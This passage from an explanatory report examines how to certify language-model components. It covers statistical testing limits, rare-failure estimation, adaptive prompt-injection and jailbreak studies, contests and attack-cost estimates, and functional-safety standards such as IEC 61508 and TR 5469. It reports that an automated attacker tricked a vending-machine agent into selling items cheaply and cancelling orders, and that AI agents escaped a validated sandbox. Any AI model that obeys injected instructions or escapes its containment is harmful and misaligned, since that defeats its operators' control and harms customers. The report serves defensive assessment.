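Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 34 years to establish the last figure. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids the problem. They found, for example, that extrapolating from the falling number of failures as programmers fix faults also requires too much testing.

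Another approach was to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure probabilities. Multiplying is correct only if the programs fail independently, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would require just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an assessor who begins with no opinion about the failure rate and then observes a long failure-free period. Such an assessor should give only about even odds that the system will survive another period of the same length. For separate tests, if every failure rate is equally likely at the start, the chance that the next m tests succeed after n successes is

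(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 emails without a failure, the chance that the next 3,000 will also have none is about 50 percent, and the chance of a full year of 500,000 emails without a failure is 0.6 percent. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice, and concluded that it would raise the level of reliability an assessor could justify, but not nearly to one failure in a billion hours. They reviewed the argument in 2011 and stood by it.

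Most language model components don't need anything so extreme. Even the strictest of the four safety integrity levels in the standard IEC 61508 requires fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands when a safety function acts only on demand. Running the 29,956 tests needed to support that claim is practical for a language model. Meeting Zhao's conditions is harder at that level, because an unfamiliar kind of email that makes up 0.1% of the mail could alone cause ten times the permitted failures if the component failed on all of it.

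### Estimates beyond the sample

Several groups have tried to estimate failure rates that are too low to count directly. Their methods save tests by relying on further assumptions.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed that checking a single answer to each request can miss harmful behavior. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when they always took the most likely token, but 74 percent produced at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

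To avoid sampling so many answers, they used importance sampling. They made an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then sampled from the copy and corrected for the difference:

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(y_i) · P(y_i) / Q(y_i)

Here k is the number of answers, h(y_i) is 1 if answer y_i is harmful and 0 otherwise, P is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and Q is the copy's. Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it once in ten. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer appears about 50 times. Each appearance counts as P/Q, or 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In the paper's tests, the method matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

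Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, an accurate judge, and a copy of the model that readily produces every important kind of failure. If the original sometimes fails in Welsh and the copy almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't show the error. Direct counts can check only the higher estimates, because 10,000 answers without a failure rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 or more but not a lower one. Some of Angell and colleagues' estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion.

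Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Another model reworded 309 of the 313 requests 25 times each and refused to reword the other four. The rewordings were not designed to make the requests more effective. For Phi-4, one rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19 percent.

A tester can apply the same correction to the choice of emails, as Zhao notes. If 1 percent of emails contain hidden text, the retailer can make them half of the tests and give each of those results a fiftieth of its usual weight. This puts more tests where failures are likely, but the retailer has to know the 1 percent figure, and weighting can't correct for a kind of email that the tests leave out.

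Extreme-value theory offers a way to predict the worst of many inputs from a smaller number. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability p that each test prompt produces a particular harmful output, and converted it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

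They found that the score of the worst prompt in n rises roughly linearly with ln n. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger n. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has p = 1 in 100,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 11.5, or by a sixth. On the fitted line, it falls by a sixth again with each further tenfold increase in n, so the forecast for p is about 1 in 15,000 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1 in 3,000 for the worst in 100,000.

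Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among as many as 90,000, and 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. About a third were too low.

The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tests, that attackers don't adapt, and that the line continues beyond the observed scores. A rare phrase that always triggers a refund would break the last assumption, because the ten highest scores don't reflect it unless a test email contains something like it.

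Some researchers look for traces inside the model instead. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied very small models, with one to four layers, on random sequences of tokens. The researchers tried to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one, for tokens where the true probability of this was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and they obtained the true probabilities by running it about 4.3 billion times.

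One of Wu and Hilton's methods splits the model's final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Importance sampling over inputs was more accurate overall, but it has to find an input that produces the token, while pairing can give an estimate without one. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like pairing because such methods offer new ways to make rare outputs less likely. Importance sampling essentially leads back to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that made it fail.

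Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens importance sampling often returned zero, while pairing tended to overestimate. Their method approaches the rare event through a series of more common events, moving through the model's activations one step at a time and estimating the chance of each step. For example, six steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance give a total chance of 1 in a million. The method did better than pairing on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally.

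Pairing could do better when underestimates were weighted more heavily, as they should be for a certificate. Both methods assume that a distribution fitted to ordinary activations also describes a region where the tester has observed no activations, and neither method was tested beyond four layers.

Nazeri and colleagues avoid that assumption by searching for harmful answers and adding up their probabilities. Their program starts from one prompt and explores the tree of possible answers, using the model's activations to choose the branches that look most harmful. Every harmful branch it finds adds a known amount to the total, so the total is a proven lower limit on the chance of harm even if the program chooses branches poorly. They asked a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama how to rob a bank, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens at temperature 0.4. The search gave a proven lower limit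 of 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer and gave a range for the chance of harm from zero to 10 percent.

The proof relies on the judge, and on the rule that an answer with a harmful beginning remains harmful however it continues. In several of the experiments, the judge was only a list of words. In one experiment about hacking a neighbor's Wi-Fi, naming the network tool Scapy counted as harmful even after a warning. The method can prove that a failure is possible but not that it is rare, because it doesn't add up the acceptable answers as BEAVER does.

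Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao lists among the candidate methods, uses what an assessor already believes about the system. Littlewood and Strigini's even odds apply to somebody with no opinion, but an assessor may have good reason to think a component is reliable. The assessor states one limited belief, such as being 90 percent sure that the failure rate is at most ε, and the method assumes the worst about everything else.

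Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the certificate would promise. The least favorable belief that fits this statement puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the rate is at most p is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

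If ε is 1 in 10,000 and p is 1 in 1,000, an assessor who starts 90 percent sure that the failure rate is at most ε needs 830 tests without a failure to become 95 percent sure that it is at most p, the promised rate. An assessor who starts 50 percent sure needs 3,270. That is more than the zero-failure rule requires, although the rule's 95 percent has a different meaning. An assessor who starts with no confidence in ε gets no assurance from this formula, however many tests succeed. The tests still have to meet all of Zhao's conditions, and the assessor has to justify the initial 90 percent with other evidence, such as how the developers built the system or how similar systems have performed.

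## Tests by attackers who adapt

A low failure rate on random emails offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying, as the earlier example of 392 tries showed. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent after 10,000 attempts and 95 percent after 29,956. An issuer needs that same number of tests, with no failures, to rule out that failure rate at 95 percent confidence. An assistant that barely qualifies for its certificate will therefore probably fail against an attacker who can make as many attempts as the issuer ran tests.

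Under the example certificate for the refund assistant, an attacker can send 1,000 emails, and fewer than 1 campaign in 20 will succeed. If the attempts were independent, each email could have at most about a 1 in 19,500 chance of success to meet that limit. At a rate of 1 failure in 1,000 emails, which is the certificate's limit for ordinary mail, 63 percent of such campaigns would succeed.

Attackers who learn from each attempt need far fewer attempts than those who guess blindly. A thief may have to try all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit lock, but if each dial clicks at the correct digit, the thief needs at most 40 tries. An assistant can give similar clues, for example when it refuses one email outright but asks for more details after another.

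### Twelve published defenses

Researchers often test a new defense on a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against attacks adapted to each one. The defenses included protective instructions, training on past attacks, filters, and checks that rely on something the attacker doesn't know. For each defense, the team chose the attack method they thought most likely to work, and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

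Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, use markers or repetition to keep the model on the user's task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded on as few as 1 percent of attacked tasks, but adapted attacks succeeded on more than 95 percent against both defenses. Adapting the attacks also raised their success rate from 2 to 96 percent against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Adapted attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90 percent of the time and past the fourth 71 percent of the time.

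Keeping a defense's design secret helped only a little. MELON, one of the defenses with a hidden check, failed in 76 percent of cases when the attack program had no information about it, and in 95 percent when the program had full details of how it worked.

On a selected subset of defenses and tasks, the search program succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. An issuer relying on the program alone would have missed almost a third of these weaknesses. Many people took part, so the comparison doesn't show that a single person is better than the program.

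Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defenses could be broken, not how much it would cost, so a retailer can't tell from their percentages whether an attacker would need $10 or $10,000. Readers also can't use the percentages to rank the defenses, because the researchers tested each one with its own original procedure where they could. They do accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

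### Ten tries per web page

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) gave attackers a much smaller budget. It tested agents that use websites on a person's behalf by putting misleading pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed a harmful action, such as downloading a malicious file. The adaptive attacker was a small open model that had a description of the defense and could try at most ten versions of each page.

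The average success rate was about 92 percent, both for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. Adaptation raised the rate only modestly, because most of the defenses had already failed against the fixed pages, where the averages were 78 and 81 percent, and several had made no difference.

Adapting the attack made the most difference against SnapGuard, the defense that had looked best. SnapGuard checks screenshots for signs of an injection. On one type of agent, the fixed attack succeeded 15.9 percent of the time against it, and the adaptive attack succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check of the page's visual complexity, which plain borders in the test screenshots had triggered. Its good score therefore depended on an accidental feature of the test pages, and no confidence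 interval would have revealed this.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector on their attack pages. It then stopped every attack, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1 percent to 39 percent for one type of agent and to 77 percent for the other. The comparison uses the fixed pages, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could adapt to the retrained detector too.

Even if the retailer accepts only 1,000 emails from an attacker, it can't stop that attacker from practicing on a similar assistant first. Pages developed against one agent also worked on two others, with average success rates between 84 and 95 percent.

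### Public contests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with a $40,000 prize fund. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no trace of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Of the attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including some against every model.

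The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 140 of them for an even chance of success against Opus and about 8 against Gemini. These rates depend both on the models and on how people used the contest. Participants could experiment freely before submitting an attack for judging, and their successes made up 3.2 percent of attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions.

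Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. However, the organizers removed only exact duplicates, so slight variations on one working attack could produce the same pattern. A more skilled group might also have done better, so the contest can't establish an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as such a bound because participants knew more than a real attacker usually would.

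An earlier contest shows how much attackers gain by sharing what works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports more than 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, or 3.4 percent. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 30 percent of the time. Attacks selected from the contest succeeded within ten queries close to 100 percent of the time against most models. They also worked on models outside the contest.

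Anthropic has tested its constitutional classifiers in public. These filter the input and output of its Claude models, and are trained on examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In the first test, which Anthropic reported in early 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Nobody found one that got full answers to all ten test questions, despite a reward of up to $15,000. But the version they tested refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

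In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible. If successes came at a constant rate, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1 per 1,000 hours. The public test's rate of one in 3,700 hours is well below that limit.

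### Hours of expert time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how long its own experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that they found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. Defeating the safeguards against biological misuse took them 10 minutes for one leading model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. They only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness for the first model, but had to develop a new attack for the second.

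Some more recent attacks have also taken only hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's team got hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's July 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6 says that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before launch. Some took only hours to find, although the testers had extensive inside information.

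This progress is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker says one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have concentrated their defenses on a few dangerous subjects. UK AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. A retailer therefore can't assume that a more capable model, or one with strong protection against biological misuse, will be harder to trick into paying a refund.

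A single measured time is weak evidence of how long the next expert will need. If experts succeeded at a constant average rate and the first success came after 7 hours, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average time to success would run from 2 to 277 hours.

### What a failed attack proves

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that one successful attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. A system that has resisted every attack so far might still have a weakness that nobody has found.

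For the same reason, nobody can refute a claim that a system is insecure. If a critic predicts that someone will eventually trick the refund assistant, ten years without an incident wouldn't prove the critic wrong. The prediction is testable only if the critic gives a time limit.

Herley is mainly concerned with security advice. He used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, but this doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one. A rule that every assistant needs a filter is also impossible to refute, because that would require an assistant known to be secure without one. A list of required measures can therefore grow as new attacks appear, but no observation can remove a measure from it.

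A certificate claims that the existing measures are sufficient, and one successful attack can refute that claim if it is worded precisely. Herley warns against conditions such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker," because nobody can convincingly show that an attacker meets them. An issuer who promises resistance to "reasonable" attacks can likewise dismiss every successful attack as unreasonable.

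*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do. If an attack fails, the claim stands for now. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that a test can at best fail to prove a defense broken, and that testers should try as hard as possible to break it.

One failed campaign is weak evidence. If it counts as a single trial, then at 95 percent confidence it rules out only success rates above 95 percent. The issuer needs 59 failed campaigns to rule out a rate of 1 in 20. Counting the 1,000 emails in each campaign as separate trials would exaggerate the evidence, because the same people write them and tend to reuse their ideas.

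A failed attack is more informative if the same attackers have succeeded elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the results of FAR.AI using one automated toolkit on four leading models in July 2026. The toolkit found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the toolkit worked on the weakest two, its failure on the other two is some evidence that they are more robust.

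### Claims limited to a budget

An issuer can respond to Herley's argument by claiming only that a particular team, with particular access, failed to break the assistant within a certain number of hours and with a certain amount of computing power. Underwriters Laboratories rates safes this way. A safe earns the rating TL-30 if expert testers using specified tools can't open its door within 30 minutes of working time. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, also account for the attacker's time, skill and equipment.

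The statement about the team describes a past test, so later attacks can't make it false. But a buyer wants to know whether similar attackers will fail in the future. Predicting that they will is reasonable only if the team resembles the attackers the buyer expects and had similar resources.

The issuer has to describe the team's access in detail. For one joint exercise, OpenAI gave the institute's testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that they could examine others separately. Ordinary users have none of this access, so ten hours of the testers' work might equal a much larger effort by outsiders, though nobody can convert one into the other precisely.

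FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker using its toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 ($24 for cyberattack requests alone) and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it was more than $14,000. FAR.AI says this is "not a certificate of safety."

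The estimated price of a jailbreak depends on how FAR.AI counts jailbreaks. The simplest measure divides total spending by the number found, but many of these may be slight variations on one another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, therefore also estimates the cost of finding just one. Human reviewers found that the automated judge had missed 21 of 85 harmful answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and errors like these make an attack look more expensive than it is.

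An issuer can also estimate the minimum cost of a successful attack when every attempt fails. If successes arrive at a constant rate per dollar, an issuer who spends $30,000 without one can be 95 percent confident that a success costs at least about $10,000 on average.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why the claim has to include the budget. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak, while the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks within hours. Both results can be correct, because experts with inside information can do things an automated toolkit can't. FAR.AI assumes an attacker who makes little effort, and says that for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. UK AISI has also published an example safety case, a structured argument about risk, for safeguards against misuse.

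### Risk as a curve

A claim about one budget leaves out what happens just beyond it. A system that withstands 40 hours of attack might fail in the forty-first or last for years. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore plot the attacker's success against the computing power spent. For each number of steps λ, they calculate

R(λ) = (attacks that succeed within λ steps) / (all attacks)

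and plot it against the average number of computing operations used up to that step. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 300 tokens, that is about 4 trillion.

The formula at the start of this section also describes such a curve, one that always approaches 100 percent, but measured curves can level off below that. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a very small model and used them on a larger one, the success rate rose to 15 percent and stayed there, however much more computing power they used.

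They compared a set of ready-made templates with PAIR, which rewrites the request, and GCG, which adds a string of tokens. The table shows how many trillion operations each attack needed, on average, to reach a 50 percent success rate on 200 harmful requests.

| Model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
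| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

The largest Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much effort to break with GCG as the smallest, but less than three times as much with the templates. A sensible attacker would use the templates, so the smaller increase better measures how much harder the larger model is to break. An issuer that tested only GCG would have overstated the improvement.

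After extra safety training, attacking the Qwen3 model took more computing power with templates and PAIR but less with GCG. With little computing power, though, PAIR does better against the model with the extra training, and with more it does better against the original. Which model is safer therefore depends on how much computing power the attacker has.

All these attacks need little compute. Even GCG took at most about ten hours on one chip for all 200 requests, or three minutes each. The study covers only small open models, stops after ten steps, and uses a small model as a judge, which makes mistakes. It also includes no attack designed for a particular defense, and such an attack would probably succeed with less compute than the curves show. The figures are more useful for demonstrating the method than for estimating the robustness of a commercial product, but an issuer could draw the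 same kind of curve for the refund assistant, with hours or dollars on the horizontal axis.

### Attackers that improve

A curve describes the attackers available on the day of the test. In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 experiments, people found weaknesses that the search program missed. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described an automated attacker that did far better than people. In a replica of Dziemian and colleagues' contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human participants. An issuer who had certified GPT-5.1 based on the human results would have greatly underestimated the risk.

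GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The retailer's refund assistant faces much the same threat.

Automated attackers can help defenders too. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That is a large improvement, but the model was trained against this attacker, and another may use different methods. Even at this rate, an attacker who made 2,000 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI says it kept discovering new threats to existing models as it trained stronger attackers.

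In 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. A company that runs its own model can respond by adding safeguards, but the new version then needs new evidence of robustness. If people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't fix their copies.

The aging of a claim is easy to calculate if attackers improve at a steady pace. If their efficiency doubles every h months, a budget of B hours shrinks after t months to

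B × 2^(−t/h)

If attackers became twice as fast every four months, an assistant that withstood 40 hours of attack would withstand only 5 hours after a year, the term of the example certificate. The four-month figure is only an illustration, and the nearest measurement is of a different skill. UK AISI reports that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. Dziemian and colleagues plan to run new contests every quarter. If the issuer retested the assistant that often, the 40 hours would shrink to about 24 before the next test.

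## Safety-integrity standards and evidence about how software was built

A certifier can test a finished component and can also ask how its developers built it. Engineers rely on this second kind of evidence for software that could injure people, because they can't test long enough to establish the very low failure rates they need. Their basic standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, whose second edition appeared in 2010. Engineers of cars, railways and process plants have their own versions.

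IEC 61508 concerns functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. A chemical plant is a better example here than the refund assistant, which wouldn't need a rating under this standard because a mistaken refund only costs money.

### From a hazard to a level

Suppose a tank bursts if its pressure rises too far. The plant's engineers start with a hazard analysis, which lists such dangers and estimates how often each would arise and how much harm it would do. They find that the pressure becomes dangerous about once in ten years, and decide that they can tolerate a burst at most once in 2,000 years. The tank therefore needs a safety function, an automatic action that keeps it safe. Here the function shuts off the feed when the pressure passes a limit. If it fails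 with probability p when needed, then

bursts per year = 0.1 × p

To keep this below 0.0005, p must be below 0.005. That falls in the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
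| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The per-demand column is for functions needed at most once a year. The per-hour column is for functions needed more often or all the time, such as a light curtain on a busy machine. The columns agree at about one demand a year. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so one failure in 100 demands is then about one failure in a million hours.

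### Worn parts and design mistakes

Engineers can calculate these figures for hardware, because parts fail at random and manufacturers know roughly how often. Suppose the relay that shuts off the feed fails dangerously at a rate λ of 0.01 per year, and staff test it every T = 1 year. A failure then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the probability that the relay is out of order when the pressure rises is about

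λT / 2 = 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005

Testing it twice a year would halve the figure.

Software doesn't wear out. If a programmer typed "less than" where "greater than" belonged, every copy has the mistake from the first day. IEC 61508 calls the resulting failures systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation.

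For such failures, the standard lists development methods and grades each one for each SIL, from "not recommended" to "highly recommended," rather than requiring developers to calculate a failure rate. From SIL 2 upward, for example, it highly recommends tests that run every statement of a program, but it highly recommends formal proof only at SIL 4. Developers have to justify omitting a highly recommended method. So when a company describes its software as "SIL 2," it usually means that the developers used methods suitable for SIL 2, and not necessarily that anyone has measured how often the software fails.

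### Failures of both kinds

Suppose someone proposes using a language model to protect the tank. The model would read the sensors, alarm messages and operators' notes, and decide when to shut off the feed.

Some of its failures would look random, such as the assistant's approval of an unjustified refund twice in a hundred tries. But there is no worn-out part to replace, and no manufacturer's table gives the failure rate, which changes with the wording of the prompt. Other failures would be systematic, such as the small model's persistent trouble with two-sevenths of 84. The standard's methods for preventing systematic failures assume that developers write a specification, turn it into a design, and can read the result.

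Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, compared these methods with the way developers train models. They found that it is hard to write complete requirements, trace a wrong output to its cause, and inspect a model's internals as a reviewer inspects code. Developers must revalidate the whole system after each retraining because nobody can tell exactly what has changed. They also point out that a trained model's outputs can be wrong even if its developers followed a reliable process perfectly.

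IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence only briefly and advises against using it for "fault correction" from SIL 2 upward. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) interprets this as AI that responds to faults in a control system, not AI that does the controlling. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) concludes that AI methods differ so much from the recommended ones that developers will have to fill the gap with other safety arguments.

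### Usage levels and technology classes

The most detailed attempt to fill this gap is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged later that year. It is a technical report, which offers information and sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by what the AI does. The last column applies its levels to the tank.

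| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | The model shuts off the feed |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | The model reports suspicious sensor readings |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | The model writes the shut-off program |
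| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | The model helps write a program that displays the pressure |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The model controls the feed in normal operation |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | The model writes shift reports on a separate computer |

Level C is easy to underestimate. A model that controls the feed badly could make the pressure dangerous once a year instead of once every ten years. The tank would then burst once in 200 years, even though the shut-off worked as well as before. Level D requires reliable separation, for which TR 5469 suggests a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. OpenAI's agents escaped from a validated sandbox in July 2026, so an issuer should not assume that the separation will hold.

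The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards don't fully cover Class II, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, no such methods were known when the report appeared, and the report gives no way to use this technology at levels A1 to C. At level D, the usual methods are enough for every class.

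One product can contain components of different classes. The code libraries that multiply a neural network's numbers can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

### No specification, and inputs chosen to deceive

In ordinary safety software, a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfills it. TR 5469 explains that training data replaces the specification in machine learning, so there are no separate statements to trace. An instruction such as "Detect all pedestrians" leaves open whether the developers thought of a person in a wheelchair. Training examples added to address one danger may also change how the model handles another, whereas a programmer can add a check for one danger to ordinary software and test it separately.

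The report's main remedy is to tie the data to the hazard analysis. Developers should check that they have enough data for every dangerous situation, that the data covers all reasonable variations of each situation, and that the results stay stable when an input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They should also keep the test data separate from the training data, if necessary by having a different team do the testing.

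Some malicious inputs break the software that runs the model, for example by overflowing its memory, and TR 5469 leaves these to existing security standards. Others, such as prompt injections, make the model compute a wrong answer while the software works as designed. TR 5469 says that existing standards and best practices are not sufficient against this second kind. It describes several defenses, such as training on attacks and randomizing the input, and notes that attackers have defeated some of them. It also warns that defenses can conflict with functional safety.

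For applications with the highest requirements, an annex suggests calculating the maximum safe radius, which is the certified radius of the proofs described earlier. Such a radius can be useful for a sensor reading, but for short harmful requests the proofs covered about two replaced tokens.

### Where a general language model belongs

TR 5469 places a car's camera network in Class II. The network's developers can specify road types, weather and times of day, and can have two people independently mark the lanes in each picture, with a third person checking a tenth of the pictures. A general language model's class is inferred from these criteria.

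Class III seems right for such a model if it is to shut off the feed by itself. Its provider chose the training text long before anyone analyzed the hazards of this tank, and the plant's engineers usually can't inspect that text. They also can't cover all reasonable variations of an input that may be any text. Progress since January 2024 has narrowed the gap but not closed it. The limits *BEAVER* computes are reliable, but each applies to only one prompt.

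A narrower use might reach Class II. If a model only sorts fixed-format alarm messages into five categories, the engineers can list the formats, collect labeled examples of each and measure the errors. The class therefore describes a model in a particular use, so a provider can't determine it once for all customers.

### A simpler function in charge

TR 5469 recommends an architecture that stays safe when the AI fails over one that depends only on making the AI better. A monitor might detect trouble and switch to a conventional backup. A conventional supervisor might let the AI act only within safe limits, as the gate in front of the payment system does for refunds. The system might also use a vote among several models.

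For the tank, the supervisor could be an ordinary pressure switch that shuts off the feed whatever the model decides. In Morikawa and Matsubara's version of this design, the supervisor must be sufficiently independent of the model, and it takes over the SIL that the model would have needed. Engineers can then treat the model as unrelated to safety. Braband and Schäbe similarly conclude that developers can avoid an extensive assessment of the AI only if it has no bearing on safety or if another system takes full responsibility for it.

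A supervisor needs something simple to check. A switch can check pressure because it is a single number, but it can't check whether a model has given a worried customer good advice about a heater. Limits that are too tight also leave little reason to use the AI, because it then does little more than imitate the limiter. A human supervisor can also add risk. In an example from TR 5469, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious.

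Voting protects less well against attackers. According to the report, inputs designed to deceive one model often deceive others with a different structure, so three models might all follow the same hidden instruction.

### The successor, and a specification for cars

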